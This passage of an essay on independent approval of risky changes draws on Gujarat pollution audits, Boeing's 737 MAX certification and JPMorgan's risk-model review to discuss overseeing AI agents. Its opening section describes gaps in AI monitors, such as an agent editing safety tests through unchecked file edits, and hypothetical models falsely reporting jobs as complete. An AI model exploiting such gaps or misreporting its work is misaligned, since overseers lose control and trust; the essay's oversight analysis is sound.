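This suggests asking for the human's input once, at the start, when she sets the limits of the job or reads the plan. The owner of a project often knows things that neither AI does, such as which files belong to a colleague, and that knowledge is wasted when she is clicking through her fiftieth prompt. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users do engage at the start.

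But people may be bad at writing the limits. In Yan's experiment, rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review. Ordinary users will forget things, a problem Yang and colleagues avoided by taking a complete set of rules from the benchmark's answer key.

Some commands have dangerous effects that neither a human nor a machine can see from the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed what the user had requested. One command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The proposed remedy is to run each command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of its effects, so the approver no longer depends on the proposer's description of the change. In the second case, the report showed the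 database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was reason enough to stop.

It is less clear whether two AI models also share blind spots because of their training. Qwen Code used one model as both agent and checker, and the other two products paired models from the same company. Yang and colleagues also gave nine models the same actions to judge, and the models' miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. This wide range doesn't settle the question, because two checkers with different miss rates can still fail on the same hard cases. Settling it would take an overlap count for pairs of AI models, like the one Anthropic's figures provide for a person and a classifier.

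A more basic gap for self-modification is that auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that people can review those edits later. In tests by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were edits of this kind. An agent would usually alter a training recipe or a safety test by editing such a file. Whoever reads the code afterwards then has to catch the change, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed silent defects in code they had been asked to oversee.

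AI reviewers also raise the question of who appoints them. Anthropic's classifier runs a quick screen, then a slower check of whatever the screen flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second stage, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. There is a good reason to accept more misses, since users who are interrupted too often turn the checks off. But Anthropic, which made that choice, also builds the agent and promotes its ability to work for hours undisturbed. A user who clicks through prompts is a poor approver, but Anthropic doesn't control how often she can refuse, as it does with the classifier.

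## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Whoever appoints a reviewer can influence how often that reviewer objects. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that measured this influence in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The experiment took the choice of auditor away from about half of the factories in the study.

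### Readings just below the limit

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure air and water pollution. The results went to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The board could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, but an auditor could not.

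The rules for auditors looked strict. Team members needed relevant science or engineering degrees, and the board recertified each team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But each plant still hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants in the ordinary system paid 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

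To check the reports, the economists sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% were over it. The re-checks put 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

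These problems were known at the time. The board thought the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, arguing that the board did not act on the reports. The court refused in 2010 and, according to a news report reposted by CAIN India, told the board to use the data rather than let it "collect dust". Auditors had little reason to improve reports that nobody used, and the board had a reason to ignore the reports because they were false.

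### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a modified scheme for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary scheme | Modified scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed approval? | The plant | The plant |
| Who decided? | The board, with the auditor's report as evidence | The same |
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
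| Who paid the auditor? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate averaging 45,000 rupees |
| What could the auditor see? | Whatever the auditor measured on visits arranged in advance | The same, with a fee that covered the measuring |
| Who could stop the plant? | The board | The board |

Auditors in the modified scheme also knew that the engineering colleges might check their work. The colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit. They could not audit plants of this size, so they were not competing with the auditors for business. In the second year, the economists tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

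False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still reported particle levels in smoke just below the limit for 39% of the plants, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Plants in the modified scheme also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

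Auditors unsurprisingly report more honestly when the plant can't fire them. The experiment is more informative because some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the modified scheme. A stricter comparison, which uses the re-checks to allow for real differences in pollution, gives a result in the same direction but is less certain because it uses far fewer readings. The firms' staff and skills were the same in both schemes, so choosing more honest auditors would have left much of the problem unsolved.

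### Twice as many inspections

The economists also tested a simpler remedy, more frequent inspections. They hired recently retired board staff, who did not depend on the plants for work, to make extra visits to randomly chosen plants. Preliminary results appear in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues for one of the study's funders. Inspections roughly doubled, from two to four per plant each year. The board sent these plants more than twice as many citations for violations and nearly twice as many warnings of closure, but it cut off utilities at hardly any more of them. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

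Duflo and colleagues suggested that the extra inspections had a weak effect because any sanction was still "several steps removed" from the visit. The board's records support this. Plants that polluted at more than ten times the limit faced a closure notice or disconnection over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. In the audit experiment, the dirtiest plants likewise accounted for the whole reduction in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Better information seems to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear a penalty.

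The economists later put more weight on a different explanation, that the extra inspections were badly targeted (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The extra visits were random, so they found fewer extreme polluters than the board's own inspections did. The board might inspect the worst suspects ten times a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one visit a year. In the economists' model, inspections that the board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Both explanations can be true, because a visit to a plant that will never face a serious penalty is badly targeted and also has no consequence.

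The estimate for adding inspections is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect of changing the auditors' terms. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude that only the change in terms worked.

A later experiment in Surat gives clearer evidence that consequences matter. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, describes 344 factories fitted with devices that sent live readings of their smoke to the regulator. Half of them, chosen at random, joined a market in which they had to trade permits to pollute. Those factories cut their emissions by 20 to 30% relative to the rest. Both groups had the same monitors, so the difference came from having to pay for the pollution recorded.

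An AI company that adds a second reviewer to every change could repeat the mistake made with the extra inspections. If the reviewer's objection only adds a comment to the file, the team proposing the change has little reason to do anything differently. The company has to decide in advance what happens when the reviewer objects, such as blocking the change until someone outside the team has resolved the objection.

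### How much was due to pay

The modified scheme changed four things together: who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and where the money came from, whether anyone re-checked the work and, in the second year, whether pay depended on accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. The experiment therefore can't show that stopping plants from paying their auditors would, on its own, have cut false reports by 80%, or even by 40%.

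Auditors in the modified scheme reported higher pollution from the start, a year before the bonus existed. When the bonus began, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary scheme. This timing suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed in the same season. The re-checks probably mattered too. When the colleges re-checked some plants in the ordinary scheme late in the second year, auditors who had recently had a client re-checked reported more accurately at plants in that scheme. They did not become more accurate at plants in the modified scheme, where re-checks were already routine.

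The economists argue that each part depended on the others. An auditor paid a higher fee but facing no re-checks could keep the extra money and still invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant. If the plant still chose the auditor, a reputation for leniency would keep attracting customers despite the occasional re-check. An auditor assigned at random for 10,000 rupees could not have afforded to take the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

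A company whose approvers are on salary can easily overlook the point about the fee. Its approvers need enough time to do the work, just as the auditors needed a fee that covered the measuring. Ben, the approver from another division who passed a change in four minutes, had nothing to gain from approving it, but nobody had given him the hours he needed to review it properly.

The re-checks are harder to copy. A college could measure the same chimney ten days later and learn whether the auditor had told the truth. A second team can check some claims about an AI change in the same way, by rerunning a coding test or measuring the cost of training again. But nobody can measure whether new training data will make a model deceptive in a situation that nobody has tried, and the harm may take months to appear. A company could instead pay approvers for agreeing with a second reviewer, but that would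 reward them for guessing what a colleague will say, and both could miss the same fault.

One way around this is to create cases with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something at random and measures whether the monitor reports it. This was unnecessary in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own and the colleges could measure it. For AI changes, creating such cases may be the closest substitute for a re-check. A company could plant bad changes in an approver's queue, as airports plant images of weapons in X-ray scans, and base part of the approver's pay on finding them.

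### Bias that survives a reward for accuracy

Many auditors in Gujarat probably knew that their numbers were false. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), argue that even financial auditors who mean to be honest are biased, and that they can't see it. In one of their experiments, students read identical information about a fictional company for sale. Each played the buyer, the seller, or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors' valuations favoured their clients. The researchers then asked the auditors to estimate privately what impartial experts would say the company was worth, and promised a reward for accuracy. Estimates from the sellers' auditors still averaged 30% higher than those from the buyers' auditors.

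Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) reported further experiments of this kind in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, in which participants' private judgements were consistent with their public ones. The researchers concluded that people believed their own slanted assessments, which would explain why the reward did not help. Money may persuade someone who is lying to give the truer figure, but someone who has read ambiguous evidence in a client's favour doesn't know a truer figure.

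People seem to become biased while they read the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of students negotiated the settlement of a lawsuit. 28% of the pairs failed to agree when the students learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

The participants in these experiments were students with small sums at stake. Professional auditors have training and a reputation to protect, but they also have larger fees and longer relationships with their clients, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. Unlike the students, auditors in Gujarat did respond to incentives for accuracy. This may be because the modified scheme also ended their dependence on the plant, whereas the students were still working for one side when the researchers offered the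 reward, and because a smoke reading leaves less room for interpretation than the value of a company.

Evidence about the safety of an AI change is often more like the company valuation. Ana, the team leader who had promised her managers a cheaper training run, might see a small rise in false reports of success and sincerely believe it was noise. A bonus for being right might not change how she interpreted it.

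### Why disclosure is not enough

A simpler remedy is to keep the approver but make her disclose her conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly, with help from advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and they inflated their advice even more when they had to disclose this. Participants who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of participants who were not told. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt that the warning made exaggeration fair.

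A listener who correctly discounts biased advice still lacks the information an unbiased adviser would have given. If Ana discloses that she has promised the cheaper run, her managers learn to distrust her approval, but they don't learn whether the training data is safe. In Gujarat, everyone knew that plants paid their auditors, so the conflict of interest was in effect disclosed. The board therefore disregarded the reports, but it still didn't know what the plants were emitting.

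### Who should choose and pay

Gujarat adopted much of the modified scheme. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the board approved changes in 2012, and its revised rules of January 2015 provided for random assignment, a set fee and re-checks by academic experts. Since March 2015, software has made the assignments, so neither auditors nor the board's officials can decide who audits whom. The board was still allotting auditors "through randomization" in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020). India's national rules of August 2025 also require random selection and bar auditors with financial, professional or family links to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

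It is less clear whether the auditors have kept reporting honestly. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

In the experiment, the economists paid auditors from a pool of research money. Under the permanent scheme, J-PAL describes plants paying a fixed cost for their audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that audits under the national rules need pooled fees, so that the audited company never pays its auditor directly. That would be safer, but the source of the money probably matters less than the power to vary it. A plant that must pay a set fee to an auditor it did not choose cannot influence the auditor by bargaining down the fee or withholding future work. A fixed fee also protects the plant, because the auditor cannot demand more in return for a clean report.

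One argument for letting a company choose its own auditor is that auditors have reputations to protect. The economists found some signs that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat's ordinary market, and they accept that reputation may matter more where a few large firms dominate. But they cite research on credit-rating agencies, a concentrated industry whose customers pay for their own ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. So a team's position inside a company can affect its judgement, even when the same employer pays everyone.

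A stronger objection is that an approver who doesn't know the company may not understand what she is reviewing. An auditor can measure smoke in a day with standard equipment, but an approver may need months to learn how an AI company trains its models. Duflo and colleagues recognise the same difficulty in financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A long assignment gives the approver time to learn the system, and the company does not have to regain power over her if someone else decides whether to renew the assignment.

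For routine changes, an AI company could apply much of this to its own staff. Software could draw each approver from a pool of qualified engineers outside the proposing team, and a separate office could set their hours and bonuses. That would stop a team leader from picking a friendly colleague. It would help much less with a change the whole company wants, such as releasing a new model, because everyone in the pool would work for the company that gains from it.

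## Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

In the United States, every aircraft design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. US aviation has relied on such employees for more than 50 years. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

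The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked at Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation into two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A flight-control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had made more powerful late in the aircraft's development, was central to both crashes.

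### Working for Boeing, acting for the regulator

Under an older system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers as its delegates. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and each dealt with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA set up a scheme, in full use by 2009, under which it can authorise a whole company, and the company then chooses the individuals.

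Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. When they approved a design, they acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA can remove a delegate for poor work, though it rarely does. In one case under the older system, the FAA first had concerns about an engineer more than three years before it decided not to renew the appointment.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. Boeing managers and advisers filtered what the representatives passed on so that fewer questions would reach the office.

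The FAA meant to delegate certification of familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones. On the 737 MAX, it first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international review that the FAA commissioned, found that safety documents about MCAS were among the work the agency first kept and later handed to Boeing.

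### How MCAS gained power

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wings. In one manoeuvre required for certification, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

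Boeing had early evidence of the danger. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

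At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting the MCAS software as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorised representative agreed.

In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to move the stabiliser further at low speeds, so that the aircraft would meet FAA rules on stalling. Two Boeing managers approved the change: Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer. Teal later told the committee's staff that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to react. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised. After the redesign, Boeing didn't reassess MCAS or analyse what would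 happen if one or more components failed.

Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual for flight crews, and the FAA agreed. The House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Knowledge of the redesign was scattered:

| Who | Role | Knew of the redesign? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's two programme managers | Approved it | Yes, but Teal didn't know about the single sensor |
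| FAA test pilots | Took part in certification flights | Yes, but they didn't tell other FAA offices |
| FAA office overseeing Boeing | Supervised the delegated work | Not until after the first crash |
| FAA group responsible for pilot training | Agreed to take MCAS out of the manual | Not until after the first crash |

During a test flight that June, MCAS repeatedly counteracted the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. An authorised representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing colleagues concluded that the software didn't violate any real requirement and made minor adjustments. The representative didn't take the concerns to the FAA, which certified the aircraft in March 2017.

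On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyer told the committee that employees had repeatedly disclosed the software to the FAA by name and described it as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA knew of MCAS, but found that disconnected groups had received the information in fragments. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports the reviewers' finding that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

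### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Leverkuhn and Teal told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but didn't regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

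These percentages may not hold for all 1,500 representatives, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer and those who feared retaliation less likely. A survey of the FAA's own aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020 has the same weakness, since only 1,814 of 7,147 employees (25%) replied. Among respondents in the service that certifies aircraft, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

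Working for a regulator evidently isn't enough to free people from a company's influence, even though the company doesn't pay their salaries. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, for instance on protecting the 787 from lightning. According to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing also inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure, while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. An outside approver who runs her own tests therefore needs control over how they are set up.

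### What only the builder knows

The FAA has good reason to delegate. The people who design a complicated system usually understand it better than anyone else, and the FAA can't match a manufacturer's staff in number or experience. The international reviewers found that the agency had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new engineers who knew little about certification. Aviation authorities around the world delegate to draw on the knowledge of manufacturers' employees. If the FAA made every finding itself with its present staff, it would have to work very slowly or sign documents it didn't understand.

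The MCAS case supports part of this argument, because the most perceptive questions came from inside Boeing. A representative asked about the single sensor almost three years before the first crash. An outsider would have needed to know a lot about the aircraft to ask the same question. Teal approved the redesign without knowing the answer, even though he was the chief engineer.

Defenders of delegation can also point to the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. The FAA's acting head still cited this record in May 2019. But it leaves out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated the flights. It also reflects pilot training, air traffic control and many aircraft designed before the FAA let manufacturers choose the FAA's representatives. Fatal crashes are so rare that a weaker approval process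 could operate for years before the safety record worsened.

The argument from knowledge shows that an approver needs help from the builders, but not that the builders should make the final decision. Boeing's representatives could have explained MCAS to FAA engineers and left the judgment to them, if the agency had enough engineers with enough time. The Navy's separate laboratory did this on Trident. The FAA, with 24 engineers for all of Boeing's aircraft, had little chance of doing the same.

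### Failures of independence and failures of information

Some of the people who could have intervened knew the facts but were too close to Boeing. Others were outside the company but lacked the facts, which is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

The clearest failure of independence concerned a cockpit alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. In August 2017 Boeing reported to its supplier that the alert didn't work on most MAX aircraft, although the approved design required it. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair and didn't inform the FAA. The representative already knew about the fault, so more information wouldn't have helped.

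The FAA group that agreed to remove MCAS from the manual didn't work for Boeing. It agreed mainly because it lacked information. Boeing had told the group that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying conditions, and nobody mentioned that the redesign had given the software more power at low speed.

The 2012 simulator result is harder to classify. Several authorised representatives knew about it, and none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. A representative with less to fear from Boeing might have reported it anyway, but a rule requiring disclosure could have had the same effect even if the representatives still worked for Boeing. Teal's approval is also ambiguous. He lacked crucial facts, but Boeing rewarded him with stock options in 2016 for keeping to the schedule. Nobody can know whether he would have stopped the redesign if he had understood it.

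The two kinds of failure also reinforced each other. Employees who wanted to avoid extra certification work described MCAS in a way that would attract less attention, and the FAA then examined it less closely. An approver who relies on the proposer's description can adopt the proposer's bias even with no stake in the outcome. Ben was in the same position when he relied on the agent's summary.

After the first crash, a draft FAA review concluded that an independent reviewer couldn't have assessed MCAS properly from Boeing's safety assessment alone. Replacing the authorised representatives with outsiders who read the same documents would therefore probably not have prevented the crashes. The international reviewers thought that FAA engineers with full knowledge of MCAS would probably have demanded a special study. They believed it would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the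 elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The reviewers had the benefit of hindsight, but their judgement suggests that the best chance of stopping the change was to give the facts to somebody outside Boeing with the expertise to use them.

The transport department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover adding new technology to an existing aircraft model. AI companies face a similar risk when they update a system that has already passed review. For example, if an agent gains permission to change files that it could previously only read, its earlier safety assessment no longer covers everything it can do.

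### Judging one's own earlier decisions

Earlier decisions, as well as pay, could bias an approver at Boeing. Teal had been chief project engineer since 2011, and the redesign altered a system that his programme had adopted. Auditors can favour the client who pays them, but people may also defend an earlier decision when they have no money at stake.

Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment with 240 business students. Each student played an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. After seeing how the chosen division had performed, the students split another $20 million between the two.

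When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million of the new money, compared with about $9 million from students who had inherited the choice. Personal responsibility made much less difference when the division had done well, so the bias was strongest when a company most needs someone to reconsider.

F. David Schoorman's *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (1988) looked for a similar effect in supervisors' ratings of 354 clerical employees at a large public organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring or promoting an employee, and had agreed with the decision, later rated that employee more favourably than supervisors who had not been involved. Those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings.

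Staw assigned responsibility at random, so his study is good evidence that responsibility caused the difference between his groups. But dividing imaginary money is very different from approving a flight-control system, and a student might reasonably have thought that the failing division needed more funds. Schoorman studied real decisions, but some of the supervisors may have been right about the candidates. Neither study tested whether engineers overlook safety faults in their own designs.

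Together they still give a reason not to let the person who approved a system decide alone whether new evidence should reverse that approval. Schoorman's result also applies to opponents, so an engineer who argued against a design and lost may be too ready to find fault with it later. Both have useful knowledge, but a third person could listen to both and make the decision.

Suppose Ana approves the cheaper training run, and a later test shows that the model reports unfinished jobs as complete. She may resist reversing her own decision even if the managers no longer care about the savings. Removing her financial interest would help, but she might still be reluctant because she had already approved the run.

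### New rules and old employers

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed both kinds of failure. To address the lack of information, it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical details, including how a system might move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA now has to review the assumptions behind a critical design feature, including those about how pilots will react, before delegating work on it.

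To protect independence, the Act required the FAA to approve each new representative and to provide advisers whom representatives can contact directly. It also prohibited companies from interfering with representatives' work. Manufacturers still select the candidates and pay their salaries.

Two months later, the inspector general still doubted that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated work. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

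The Act also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the management of its representatives. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who loses work first in a downturn. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw Boeing's safety culture differently.

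In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards.

Later that month, the FAA began letting its delegates at Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. These certificates clear individual aircraft for delivery and are separate from design approvals. The FAA had taken this power away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that the agency let Boeing certify all aircraft of both types from late July 2026, after eight months in which the two had made comparable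 findings about production quality. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA's administrator expects this to free government inspectors to look for defects earlier in manufacturing.

The alternating weeks are useful evidence that company employees can inspect as well as outsiders. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and Boeing's inspectors may be less careful once the comparison ends. Boeing and the FAA also inspected different aircraft, so we can't tell from their similar totals whether each would have caught the faults the other missed.

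Inspecting a finished aircraft is also easier than judging a new design. An inspector can compare the aircraft with approved drawings and standards, but there was no approved answer for how much power MCAS should have. An aircraft built perfectly to the 2017 design would still have had the dangerous software.

An AI company could run a similar comparison by having its own engineers and outside reviewers check routine changes in alternate weeks. It would learn more if it sometimes gave both groups the same change without telling either, because it could then see which faults only one group catches.

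## Banks that check changes to their own risk models

Large banks use formulas to estimate how much they could lose, and a trading desk with a low estimate can usually take bigger positions. The people who want a low estimate may also write the formula. In 2011, US bank regulators asked banks to have each formula checked by people who neither wrote it nor used it, which is stricter than ordinary separation of duties.

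### What separation of duties stops

The practice began in bookkeeping. A clerk who both takes in cash and keeps the ledger can pocket a payment and not record it. If a colleague keeps the ledger, the clerk needs the colleague's help to hide the theft. Honest mistakes are also more likely to surface, because the cash won't match the ledger.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied a version of the rule to computer design in 1975, arguing that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one because, when different people or organisations hold the keys, no single accident or breach of trust will open it. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson built the idea into a formal model of commercial computing, in which whoever certifies that a program handles the accounts correctly may not run it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its current catalogue of security controls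 for US federal systems, directs organisations to decide which duties different people must hold and to set access rights to match. In a software team, this usually means the programmer who writes a change can't release it.

Separating duties stops one person from acting alone, but not two people who want the same thing. Clark and Wilson recognised that employees could collude, and suggested picking participants at random so that conspirators couldn't count on being paired. Software in Gujarat now assigns auditors in much the same way. But people can want the same thing without conspiring. If Ana and her deputy both want the cheaper training run, the deputy can approve it and the company will still have separated the duties.

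AI agents make it easier to satisfy the rule without involving a second person. When Ana tells an agent to write a change and then approves it herself, the log lists the agent as the author and Ana as the approver.

### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the danger of loss from a formula that is wrong or misused. The regulators generally wanted validation, which tests whether a model performs as intended, to be done by people who weren't responsible for developing or using the model and had no stake in whether it passed. One trader checking another's formula would satisfy ordinary separation of duties but not this standard.

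They asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They said this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are more separate from its developers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence means having enough technical skill to analyse the model. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

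The regulators treated independence as a means to an end. They let developers and users do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed it. They also thought independence should be judged more by what reviewers did than by whom they reported to.

### JPMorgan's new formula

JPMorgan Chase had a separate Model Review Group when its Chief Investment Office sought approval for a new risk formula in January 2012. The office invested the bank's spare deposits, and its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which were in effect bets on whether companies could repay their debts. Senator Carl Levin's letter to three bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), describes how this portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in face value in three months. By December its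 losses exceeded $6.2 billion.

The formula calculated value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose in a day under ordinary market conditions. If a portfolio has a value at risk of $100 million at 95% confidence, its losses should stay below $100 million on 19 days out of 20. A bank can set a limit on this figure and require any trading desk that exceeds it to reduce its positions.

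In January the London portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit. A unit over its limit normally had to start cutting its exposure immediately, unless everyone who had granted or accepted the limit approved an exception, according to internal slides listed in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the record of a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations hearing on the losses. The traders had estimated that shrinking the portfolio to meet a separate target, for the capital the bank had to hold against its risks, would cost between $400 million and $516 million.

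One of the investment office's own modellers had built a new formula that offered another way to bring the reported risk under the limit. The writer of an internal email estimated that it would put the office's value at risk near $76 million instead of more than $115 million, and wrote that "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday." The Model Review Group approved the formula at the end of the month, and the reported risk roughly halved. When the bank went back to the old formula in May, it restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

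JPMorgan employed both the reviewers and the people who wanted the change, but the reviewers worked in a different office. They could examine the model and reject it. In those respects they were better placed than Boeing's authorised representatives.

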